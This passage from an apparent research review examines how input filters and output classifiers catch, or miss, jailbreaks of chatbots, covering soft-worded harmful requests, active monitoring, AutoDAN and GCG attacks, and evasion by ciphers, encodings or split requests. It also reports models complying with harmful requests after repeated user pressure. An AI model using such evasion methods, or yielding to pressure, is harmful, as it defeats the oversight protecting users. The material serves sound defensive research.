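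Karne gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight tries at every version. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests and 12 of the blunt ones at least once. In total, it refused 344 requests every time they were blunt but answered them at least once when they were softer. Some indirect requests might have been milder questions that deserved an answer, so Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344, or 86%.

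Karne then ran four open classifiers as input filters, with each threshold set to flag 1% of a sample of harmless prompts. The best one passed 153 of the 344 requests in a wording that Gemma answered, and the worst passed 321. With any of these filters in front of Gemma, a good output classifier would flag many answers to requests that the filter had passed, even though no one had built an attack.

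Soft wording is a jailbreak in the broad sense, because it gets help that the model refuses when asked bluntly. But it isn't a meaningfully new technique, and operators can train a filter to catch it. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of openness, the share of answered requests that it caught rose from 24% to 89%. Karne wrote the indirect versions for the experiment, so the results don't show how often or why real users phrase harmful requests that way.

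One check is to rewrite the request bluntly and run the input filter again. If the filter flags the blunt version, it covers the subject but missed the original because of its wording. If it passes the blunt version too, its coverage or threshold is at fault. Another experiment by Karne supports this use of bluntness. Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests. Qwen3Guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model answered, and after the shift it flagged all of them.

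The reviewer should also read the earlier messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that first refused a harmful request became substantially more likely to comply when a simulated user kept pressing. If a user keeps rewording the same request after several refusals, that is good evidence that they are trying to get around the safeguards, and much stronger evidence than a single odd message.

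### Where did the harmful part come from?

Sometimes the user asked for nothing harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of an innocent question about how toxic a pesticide is, where several paragraphs into the answer the model explains how to make it. If a reviewer could delete the harmful part and still have a full answer to the question, that suggests the model over-answered. This test is less clear for dual-use requests, because people disagree about what the user wanted. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious using the prompt alone, and acknowledge that they leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

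A retrieved document can also cause the flagged answer. The user's message will then look ordinary, but the answer will contain something that only a passage in the document explains. To confirm this, the operator needs a record of everything the model read. The operator can test it directly by removing the suspect passage and running the request again, although the answer may change for other reasons.

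*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) looks at a third case, in which users supply harmful text themselves and ask for something routine, such as a translation into French. This is easy to confuse with the previous two cases, but here the model does exactly what the user asked, and no third party has planted an instruction. The translation still spreads dangerous knowledge to people who couldn't read the original. The reviewer can recognise this case by comparing the answer with the user's text. Because the harmful text was in the prompt, an input filter that read the whole prompt had a chance to catch it.

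When someone gets a harmful answer past both of Astroware's classifiers, the company uses a simple rule to decide which layer failed. If the prompt was itself harmful under the company's policy, the attack becomes training data for the input filter. If the prompt was acceptable, or harmful in a way that the input filter couldn't have recognised, the attack becomes training data for the output classifier. The same rule would work for answers that the output classifier flags. It is weakest when a disguise is only partly successful, because it then depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement of what the input filter could have recognised.

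### How often do the prompt and the answer disagree?

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) measured this across seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 6,000 prompts from four public collections. One collection contains openly harmful instructions, two mix ordinary requests with prompt injections, and one contains real user questions, which the researchers treated as benign.

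A language model acting as judge then labeled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent. The researchers dropped 56 unclear cases, which left 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with one on 95% and with the other on 93%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. Despite this agreement, one person marked 161 answers as harmful and the other only 103.

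The prompt and answer labels agreed in only 50.46% of pairs, and the agreement score after allowing for chance was 0.06 out of 1. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but 1,535 answers, or 3.66%, were harmful. Most of the disagreement therefore came from malicious prompts that got safe answers, which is the opposite of a flagged answer to an unflagged prompt. At least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts were safe.

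Roughly 35 to 65 of the harmful answers came from prompts labelled benign, which is 0.2% to 0.3% of all answers to benign prompts and 2% to 4% of all harmful answers. This estimate is calculated from the published number of prompts with each label, the number of harmful answers and the overall agreement.

In a real service, a much larger share of harmful answers could come from unflagged prompts. The prompt labels came with the public collections, whereas a real input filter would miss some malicious prompts. The judge also checked for compliance with a malicious intent, so it may have missed harmful answers to people without one.

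The answers differed a lot between models. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those 509, 159 drew one from only a single model, and just 18 drew one from all seven. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from one chatbot may therefore get a safe answer from another, and an input filter that works the same way for every model can't account for this.

In a second experiment, which gives the paper the "partial generation" in its title, Mishra and colleagues retrained five classifiers on their data and tested them with different amounts of the answer. The scores combine precision and recall across all thresholds, and random guessing would get about 0.04. A version of Llama Guard scored 0.05 when given only the prompt and 0.885, the highest score, when also given the whole answer. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 with only the prompt and 0.65 to 0.71 with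 the whole answer. With about a third of the answer, the classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores.

The answer contains a lot of information about harm that the prompt lacks, and much of it comes early. The comparison probably understates how useful the prompt is, because the researchers trained the classifiers on prompts together with answers and then hid the answers during testing. They also tested fixed portions of finished answers, not a system that stops answers as they are generated. All the prompts were single messages, so the study leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation.

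### Why both classifiers need the same written policy

Part of the disagreement in that study comes from the labels. In two of the four collections, "malicious" means that the prompt is an injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. Someone can use an injection to make a chatbot write something harmless, and then the prompt is correctly labeled malicious and the answer is correctly labeled harmless.

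The same problem arises when an operator compares an input filter with an output classifier. An output classifier that covers insults can flag a rude answer when the input filter was never set to look for rudeness. Astroware avoids this by using the same constitution for HaloGuard 2.0 as for its input filter, HaloGuard 1.0. The constitution contains 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. *HaloGuard 2.0* states that an operator can therefore compare the two verdicts on an exchange and audit any disagreement.

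The verdicts can still differ for good reasons, since a model may answer a harmful request safely. Astroware therefore labels each answer by its own content instead of copying the prompt's label. The shared constitution removes only disagreement about which subjects count.

Policy differences are common enough to distort the results. When Astroware reviewed 3,107 apparent errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard on benchmark tests, it attributed 18.1% to policy disagreement, 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests, and about two-thirds to real mistakes by the model. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. Astroware made these judgements under its own policy, and another company might have sorted the errors differently.

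Even a single policy can set different criteria for prompts and answers. Under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the classifier should flag prompts that raise potentially harmful topics or try to draw out unsafe answers, and answers that deliver harmful information or advice. The policy also has a "jailbreak" category that applies only to prompts. If Qwen3Guard flags both the prompt and the answer in a successful jailbreak, it may label the prompt as a jailbreak and the answer as violence, so operators shouldn't expect the categories to match.

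Threshold settings can also cause a flag on the answer but not the request. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether controversial texts count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest version had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line in different places. If an operator ran Qwen3Guard in loose mode on prompts and strict mode on answers, the settings alone would cause second-layer flags on controversial conversations.

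A policy may also have rules that an output classifier can't apply without the prompt. Under OpenAI's revised rules on illicit behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if the user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

Two classifiers given the same written policy can still apply it differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how Llama 4 and Llama Guard applied the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, to posts. Llama Guard often missed insults, profanity and graphic material that the policy explicitly defined, while Llama 4 followed the policy on insults and profanity. The test used social media posts, but an operator who gives two different classifiers the same policy runs the same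 risk.

An operator can measure the remaining difference by running both classifiers on the same labelled exchanges, with thresholds set on a common basis. Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag the same share of the same harmless prompts. This allows a much better comparison than giving every classifier the same threshold, because a score of 0.8 can mean quite different things in two classifiers.

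### The same signal in an exchange classifier

An exchange classifier should still give this signal when it passes the prompt and then raises its first flag during the answer. This is an inference from the design Cunningham and colleagues describe, not something they measured.

Cunningham and colleagues found that some attackers broke a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so the prompt looked innocent. These attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it had to put the pieces back together. A first flag at that moment would be much stronger evidence of a disguised request than a flag on the prompt.

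Using one classifier also removes most of the policy problem, since the same model judges both sides, but it makes the two verdicts less independent. A prompt might score 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8, and a few harmless words of the answer might then raise the score to 0.81. This counts as a second-layer flag even though nothing important has happened. To identify such cases, an operator would need to record the prompt's score and the position of the first flag. A rise from 0.1 to 0.95 halfway through an answer deserves more attention than a small rise across the threshold in the opening words.

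In a cascade, the operator should count only the final verdict. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live Claude traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on them. The linear probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The full system would therefore have let through nearly all the exchanges that the probe sent on.

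### How many flags are new jailbreaks?

The rarity of harm also affects what a flag means. Suppose an input filter lets through 10 million exchanges. Of these, 1,000 are new bypasses, where a user has found a new way past the filter and the model's refusals, and 500 are harmful answers to innocent requests. The rest are harmless. The output classifier catches 60% of each harmful group. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

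| | False positive rate of 0.05% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| New bypasses flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Harmful answers to innocent requests flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 5,900 | about 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are new bypasses | 10% | 32% |

At the higher false positive rate, a reviewer has to read about ten flagged exchanges to find one new bypass. Only one in 10,000 of the original exchanges was a new bypass, so the classifier cuts the reading needed to find one by a factor of about 1,000. Lowering the false positive rate to a fifth roughly triples the share of flagged exchanges that are new bypasses. The share can't reach 100%, because even a classifier with no false alarms would flag the 300 harmful answers to innocent requests. The classifier misses 400 new bypasses at either rate.

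The numbers are invented, and the example is optimistic. It assumes that the operator can lower the false positive rate without catching fewer harmful answers. Raising the threshold would usually mean catching fewer of them too, so the second column describes a better classifier. The example also leaves out harmful requests that the filter missed, injected documents and policy differences, which would add flags that aren't new bypasses.

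The false positive rates are plausible for a narrow subject. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for weapons-related content, counting both correct and mistaken flags, so its false positive rate can't have been much higher than that. A classifier with a broad policy may do far worse. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe answers in its six English tests. Those tests contain many deliberately difficult cases, so the rate on everyday conversations should be much lower, but it would have to fall nearly 300-fold to reach 0.05%.

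### What a harmful answer does and doesn't prove

When a reviewer confirms that a flagged answer is harmful and that the user wanted it, both the input filter and the model's refusals have failed. An input filter may miss harmful intent if the user disguises it in a way that the filter's training data didn't cover. An output classifier can flag dangerous instructions without knowing the technique that produced them, as long as the instructions themselves are still recognisable. This is the main argument for using these flags to discover attacks.

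At the same false positive rate, the seven classifiers in Karne's main test were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch an indirect request when the model refused it as when the model answered it. An input filter is therefore weakest on the requests where a miss does damage. The output classifier's correct flags all come from that group, so they are much more useful for repairing the filter than another thousand blunt requests that the model would have refused.

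But counting failed barriers can exaggerate what the user achieved. If soft wording both lowers the filter's score and makes the model less likely to refuse, the two barriers have failed for the same reason, and a person with no particular skill could have caused both failures.

A confirmed flag may not reveal a new failure, because the user may have copied a jailbreak that the operator already knows about but hasn't fixed. To find out, the reviewer has to compare the prompt with earlier attacks, ideally by technique, because two prompts can use the same trick but have few words in common.

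The failure may not be repeatable either, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the requests varied between refusal, partial help and full help. Some of this variation came from the language model that labelled the answers. The four models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger chatbots may be more consistent.

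An operator who wants to know whether a flagged prompt works reliably should therefore run it several times. Larsen found that for one model a single run matched the verdict from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and recommends ten runs when the tests cover a range of temperatures. The flag still matters if these runs don't reproduce the answer, because an attacker can also try again. A prompt that works one time in eight will probably work at least once for someone who sends it twenty times. The operator should test the model that produced the answer, because prompts in Mishra and colleagues' study rarely made all seven models fail.

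The user's intent is the hardest thing to establish. A novelist, a worried parent and someone planning a poisoning could all ask the same indirect question and get the same harmful answer. Repeated attempts after refusals suggest that the user knew the request was forbidden, as does an elaborate disguise. Without either sign, the operator can call the answer a safety failure but has little basis for calling the user an attacker.

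## Do answer flags find attacks that the input filter missed?

In the closest published test, answer flags did find attacks that the input filter missed, but most of the flags had nothing to do with jailbreaks, so the researchers needed further checks to pick out the real ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector that reads only the prompt, and so works as an input filter, with "active monitoring", which starts from a flagged answer and works back to the prompt that caused it.

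### Ten months of jailbreaks

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, needed dated examples to see how a detector performs as attacks change. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Archived copies of the site supplied 76 usable texts and their vote histories. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws favoured texts with the most votes, to imitate newcomers who use well-known jailbreaks, and half favoured texts gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. The remaining 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection taken from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers discarded most of that collection, which included many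 long role-play stories written to get one kind of explicit content.

Every jailbreak in the dataset is a reusable block of text with a place for a harmful question, and the researchers put a different question in each copy. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

The jailbreak texts are real, but how often each one appears depends on the researchers' guess about how people choose them. The dataset repeats 76 texts an average of about 40 times each, which probably makes detection easier than it would be in real traffic.

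### A prompt detector that never changes

Piet and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the first month of data, which people had labelled, and tested it on the following nine months. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end, even though the attackers in this dataset weren't reacting to the detector.

When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the version that never changed. Retraining on correct labels from people did no better. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's attacks. It wouldn't work for a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

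Active monitoring is meant to catch attacks that the prompt detector misses, so it needs evidence from another source. Piet and colleagues considered using the detector's verdicts to choose which prompts to investigate, but rejected the idea because the monitor would have skipped every attack the detector missed.

### From a flagged answer to a confirmed jailbreak

Active monitoring has three stages, and it runs after the model has answered, so it finds attacks without blocking them.

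The method first keeps only the prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation service flags as harmful. The researchers chose this service over two versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and others because it was the most accurate in their tests and had the lowest false positive rate, at 1.14%. This stage removes nearly all ordinary traffic, which matters because the later stages need about ten extra answers for every prompt they examine.

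It also drops jailbreaks that got a harmless answer. Piet and colleagues accept this because there is little to fix if the model resisted the jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked but came with a mild question, they expect somebody to use it again with a worse one. That expectation is reasonable for a jailbreak that spreads on forums, but not for one that an attacker keeps private and uses only a few times.

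The output classifier may flag an answer because of the question alone, so the next stage separates the question from the text around it. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, returns the harmful question and a copy of the prompt with a blank where the question was. It did this correctly 95% of the time.

The monitor then fills the blank with ten other harmful questions, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. Each question asks for a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The researchers chose questions that Mistral and a similar model, Vicuna, refuse when asked plainly but answer when the questions are placed inside a well-known jailbreak. OpenAI's service checks the ten answers, and the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak if five or more kinds of harm appear.

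Counting kinds of harm is better than counting harmful answers because a model sometimes ignores the new question. If the prompt is a long story written to produce one kind of violent scene, Mistral may continue the story whatever question fills the blank. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way. The table shows how the test should treat four prompts whose answers the moderation service flagged.

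| Prompt | What happens with the ten new questions | Kinds of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless question containing an alarming word | Nothing surrounds the question, so the model refuses all ten | 0 | Not a jailbreak |
| A harmful question, asked plainly, that the model happened to answer | The same | 0 | Not a jailbreak |
| A story that works for only one harmful purpose | The model ignores the questions and continues the story | 1 | Not a jailbreak |
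| A reusable jailbreak | The model answers most of the questions | 5 to 10 | Jailbreak |

### How well it worked

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1%, the share missed, as the share caught.) These figures imply that the moderation service flagged the answers to about 85% of the attempts, since active monitoring can catch only those.

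The 95.9% figure probably overstates how well the monitor catches jailbreaks. The researchers appear to have used the moderation service to decide which answers were harmful, and the same service is the monitor's first stage. If the service overlooked a harmful answer, the jailbreak would then count as a failed attack rather than one the monitor missed. The figure therefore measures how well the later stages confirm a jailbreak after the service flags an answer, and gives little information about how many harmful answers the service overlooks.

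Piet and colleagues looked at a sample of the jailbreaks the monitor missed. Some nearly filled the amount of text Mistral can read, leaving little or no room for an answer. Others failed to persuade the model or carried a question that wasn't very harmful. Among the jailbreaks that did get a harmful answer, the monitor mostly missed those that were weak or worked for only one question.

There were two kinds of false alarm. Mistral sometimes answers a plainly harmful request with no jailbreak, and a prompt that has got past its refusals once tends to do so again when the questions change. The moderation service also flagged harmless text containing words like "wound" or "abuse". The later stages should remove both kinds, as in the table, but some false alarms remained.

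Overall, active monitoring did worse than the retrained prompt detector, which caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. There would have been little reason to use active monitoring if the attacks of 2023 had been the only concern.

### Attacks the prompt detector had never seen

The comparison changed when the researchers tested two attack methods missing from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Both use a program to search for text that makes a model comply, whereas people wrote the dataset's jailbreaks by hand. The researchers generated 32 attack texts with AutoDAN and 24 with GCG, and combined each with 50 harmful questions.

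| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Prompts that drew a harmful answer | 77% | 74% |
| Harmful cases caught by active monitoring | 51% | 79% |
| Harmful cases caught by the retrained prompt detector | 10% | 14% |
| All prompts caught by active monitoring | 40% | 59% |
| All prompts caught by the retrained prompt detector | 9% | 12% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that checking answers catches attacks that checking prompts misses. The prompt detector had learned to recognize 2023 jailbreaks, and these attacks looked different, but the answers they produced were harmful in familiar ways.

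The table probably understates how much the answers revealed. If the moderation service decided which cases were harmful, it had flagged the answer in every one, and the monitor lost 49% and 21% of them in its later stages. The researchers blame the stage that separates the question from the surrounding text, which fails when part of the prompt is nonsense. Someone reading the flagged exchanges might have recognised many of the attacks that the automatic check missed.

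The prompt detector had never trained on machine-made attacks, so its scores are also not a fair measure of what input filters can do in general. A filter trained on such attacks might do much better. There were only 56 attack texts, so a few unusual ones could have moved the percentages a lot.

### What it caught among the detector's own misses

Piet and colleagues also examined the jailbreaks in their main dataset that the retrained prompt detector had missed. Of these, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught 75% of that group, or about 43% of all the missed jailbreaks. Most of the rest had not produced a harmful answer.

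An operator would want this measurement, but it almost certainly rests on a handful of cases. The researchers give percentages without counts. The detector missed about 0.2% of roughly 3,500 jailbreaks, which is seven. If four of the seven drew harmful answers and the monitor caught three of those four, that would produce the reported 57% and 75%. This reading also fits the paper's finding that the two systems together caught 99.97% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, which is one miss in about 3,000.

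Adding active monitoring raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. In this dataset, that means catching roughly three or four more jailbreaks and wrongly flagging about 20 more harmless prompts. The trade looks poor if flags block users automatically, but much better if an analyst reads them, since many people could be using each new attack. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to bring possible new threats to analysts, and doubt that its verdicts are accurate enough to retrain a detector automatically.

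### Fifty-four jailbreaks in 1,200 flagged answers

The most useful number for judging a raw answer flag comes from how the researchers cleaned their data. WildChat records what real people typed, so the prompts they had taken from it as harmless probably included some jailbreaks. To find them, the team had Mistral answer each prompt and ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 1,200. The researchers read the prompts behind all 1,200 and found 54 jailbreaks.

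Of the flagged answers, 4.5% came from a jailbreak, so an analyst would have to read about 22 flagged exchanges on average to find one. That is still far less than reading everything, because only 6% of the roughly 19,700 answers were flagged. But nobody read the other 94%, so it isn't known how many jailbreaks got an answer that the service didn't flag.

The researchers don't say what caused the other 1,146 flags. If the service had the same false positive rate here as in their earlier tests, 1.14%, false alarms would explain only about 220 of them. Most of the rest would then be harmful answers to people who had directly asked for something harmful or had asked an innocent question. These ordinary causes seem to have been far more common than jailbreaks in this sample.

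The later stages of active monitoring would have left far fewer flagged prompts to read. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would wrongly label at most about 200 of the 19,650 harmless prompts as jailbreaks. If it caught 95.9% of the 54 jailbreaks, as it did in the dataset overall, it would correctly label 52. About one in five of the prompts it labeled as jailbreaks would then be real ones, compared with one in 22 for the raw flag.

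No input filter had screened these prompts, so the 4.5% is an imperfect estimate for second-layer flags. A filter would have raised the share of jailbreaks among the remaining flags by blocking many openly harmful requests before the model answered, but it would also have lowered that share by blocking the better-known jailbreaks. The paper doesn't contain the data to show which effect is larger.

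### Why a 2023 model is a weak guide to current ones

Mistral-7B refused much less than current chatbots do, and the researchers list its weak safety training as a cause of their false alarms. The Gemma model in Karne's experiment, by contrast, almost never answered a blunt harmful request. A service built on a model like Gemma would give far fewer harmful answers to plain requests, so a larger share of its harmful answers should come from people who had worked around the refusals. But its classifier would still raise false alarms at much the same rate, and these would make up a larger share of a smaller number of flags. The share of jailbreaks among all flags could therefore rise or fall.

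The test with ten new questions also depends on the model. A jailbreak that works on a large current model may use instructions too complicated for a small one to follow, so the test could miss it if run on Mistral. An operator would do better to run the test on the model that gave the original answer.

Attacks on well-defended models also tend to be less reusable. In the contest that Anthropic ran for Sharma and colleagues, attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Of the 113 reports they submitted, only nine contained substantive answers to more than six questions, and none to all ten. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. A rule that requires five successes in ten would dismiss many attacks that had obtained some real information.

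Counting kinds of harm also works poorly for a classifier that covers a single subject. Anthropic's classifiers look for weapons information, so ten questions that the model answered would all count as one kind. An operator could count answered questions instead, but would then need another way to tell whether the model had answered each new question or repeated an earlier answer.

Piet and colleagues also studied only single messages written by people who didn't know about the detector. The attackers in Anthropic's contests knew that classifiers checked both requests and answers, and some disguised both. Active monitoring would never examine such an exchange if the disguise kept the moderation service from flagging the answer.

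### What developers have published

Companies that run both kinds of classifier could answer much of this question from their own records by counting the answers that the output classifier flagged after the input filter had passed the prompt, and having people check a sample. Some of their published figures come close to this.

The clearest evidence of what an output classifier adds comes from the replayed attacks in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers paper. Adding the output classifier cut the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had gotten past both the model's refusals and the input filter. But the classifiers in this test were prototypes that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product. An input filter that strict leaves the output classifier fewer and perhaps more unusual attacks to catch. Sharma and colleagues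 also don't report how an output classifier does on its own, so we can't tell how many attacks both layers would have stopped.

A second test in the same paper comes even closer to answering this question. The researchers ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against their improved system, which blocked 96.7% of them. To check whether the output classifier stopped answers soon enough, they picked out the second-layer flags, meaning attacks that it had blocked after the input filter passed them. They cut each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge whether the visible part was already harmful. It was in 117 cases. The paper doesn't give the total number of second-layer flags, so the results show only that the output classifier alone caught at least 117 attacks, and caught those too late. Because every prompt was an attack, the test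 also couldn't show how many such flags would be false alarms in normal use.

In the same paper, the researchers held back 5,681 prompts that used attack methods missing from the training data. Input filters tended to do worse on these than on familiar attacks, with a smaller drop for larger filters, but output classifiers did better. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. An attack can be new to the input filter but produce an answer much like other harmful answers, so the output classifier's task isn't really new. Some of the unfamiliar attacks also seem to have made the model's answers worse, and garbled answers may look more suspicious.

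The first explanation fits AutoDAN and GCG, which used strange prompts but produced ordinary answers. The second is less encouraging, because the output classifier would lose that advantage against a better attack that left the answer intact.

Figures from live use are less detailed. Cunningham and colleagues give only one flag rate for Claude traffic, which combines flags raised on the prompt with flags raised during the answer. For the public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic counts 339 people who passed at least one question and more than 300,000 chats between them. It reports how many people reached each level, but not which classifier stopped the others. It lists ciphers and encodings, used to get around the output classifier, among the most successful strategies. That suggests the output classifier was stopping people whose prompts had already got past the input filter, but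 doesn't show how often.

Astroware applies its rule for deciding which layer failed as part of a weekly cycle. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, outside attackers have four days to attack a chatbot agent protected by input and output classifiers. The company then spends three days sorting the successful attacks and retraining. It publishes no totals, but even totals would not show whether the output classifier catches attacks that the input filter missed. The record contains only attacks that beat both classifiers, so it leaves out any that the output classifier caught.

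Astroware publishes error rates for each classifier separately. Its small input filter missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and its output classifier missed 19.5% of harmful answers, on different sets of tests. If both rates applied to the same 1,000 harmful exchanges, the input filter would miss 95. If the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes, the output classifier would catch about 76 of those 95. But if they tended to miss the same exchanges, it could catch far fewer, and in the worst case none.

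The separate rates can't show which is closer to the truth, and one of Astroware's results is a reason for caution. On WildGuardTest, a public test that includes many jailbreak attempts, the input filter had an F1 of 95.9, while the output classifier had an F1 of only 71.9 and missed 30.1% of harmful answers. Astroware lists testing the two together on the same material as future work.

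## Which attacks do both layers miss?

An attack gets past both layers when the input filter doesn't flag the prompt and the output classifier doesn't flag the answer. The exchange then looks like ordinary traffic. These attacks matter more than the ones that raise flags, because the answer isn't blocked and nobody learns that the technique exists.

### What a quiet monitor can mean

The number of second-layer flags that come from real attacks is a product of three things:

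$$F = A \times m \times c$$

Here A is the number of attacks that can get a harmful answer from the model, m is the share of them that the input filter misses, and c is the share of those misses that the output classifier catches. F, the number of flags, is close to zero if any of the three is close to zero. This is good news if A or m is low and bad news if c is low, but you can't tell which from F alone.

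Suppose three people find new ways past the input filter in one week, and each uses theirs once. If c is 0.8, the chance that all three go unflagged is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so a week without flags would be strong evidence that there hadn't been three such attacks. If c is 0.05, the chance is 86%, and a week without flags would be almost no evidence. Operators need to know c for attacks that nobody has reported, but they can only measure it on attacks they know about.

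If the classifier flags a chatbot's answers to a user for several days and then the flags stop, the user may have given up or may have found a disguise that works.

Organised attacks on a system are better evidence than a lack of flags in live traffic, but they can also miss some jailbreaks. In Anthropic's paid contest against its two-stage cascade, participants made 569,000 attempts, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

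The program that grades a test can miss successful attacks too. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) with a much stronger one as graders. A small grader could agree with the strong one on nearly four-fifths of the responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because it labelled answers that complied with a disguised request as evasive. Agreement stayed high because most responses were refusals, which the small grader labelled correctly. The paper recommends publishing how many responses the grader put in each category, since a nearly empty "complied" category is a warning sign.

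### An output classifier that judges the prompt

A second layer adds little if the output classifier has learned to judge the prompt, as the first version of HaloGuard had. In Astroware's matched-pair test, described earlier, it flagged only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of the 332 pairs of safe and harmful answers. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%, so it flagged about 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the safe ones. Tested only on harmful answers, it would have looked like a mediocre output classifier. The results on safe answers show that most of its flags had little to do with what the model wrote. Its flags on harmful answers also typically came 40 tokens too early.

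The cause was the training data, where 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. So the classifier could do well in training by settling on a score at the start, when it had seen the whole prompt but hardly any of the answer.

Such a classifier adds little to an input filter, because a disguise that makes a prompt look innocent to the filter will often fool a second program that is also judging the prompt. The pairs in which it flagged neither answer are the worrying ones, because the classifier received the harmful text and its verdict didn't change. It would still catch some attacks that the filter misses, since two prompt classifiers with different training make somewhat different mistakes, but an operator would be wrong to count it as a check on the answer.

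Astroware needed several attempts to fix this. In an early experiment, it relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. Astroware then trained the classifier on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, written by different models. The share of test pairs it classified correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six public tests improved by only 0.16 points. Astroware thinks the classifier had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. In the final training set, the same model writes both answers in a pair, with similar vocabulary and length, and a separate judge checks the labels.

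The repaired classifier had an F1 of 83.6 on the public tests, against 72.8 for the first version, and 38% fewer false positives. But *HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair score for the released model. Astroware made that model by averaging the first version with the retrained one, which gives up some of the ability to catch harm midway, so the released model's score is probably well below the best that retraining achieved. The test pairs shared no prompts with the new training data but came from the same process, which would favour any repaired model.

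### How much harm does the released version miss?

The table shows the share of harmful answers each version missed on the public tests. The figures come from the company's own report, and no independent group has confirmed them.

| Test | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| BeaverTails | 32.5% | 19.4% |
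| SafeRLHF | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| All six pooled | 30.2% | 19.5% |

WildGuardTest is the exception, and its many jailbreak attempts make it the test most relevant to this section. The released version of the classifier missed about 85 of the test's 282 harmful answers, slightly more than the first version, while its false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%. The new training taught the classifier not to flag safe answers to alarming prompts, but it did not teach it to recognise more of the harmful answers. Astroware names this test as the main target of its next round of training.

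HaloGuard has fewer than a billion parameters, so it may not represent what a large company can build. Larger open classifiers did better on WildGuardTest, where the best had an F1 of 80.7 compared with HaloGuard's 71.9, but even that one was far from catching everything.

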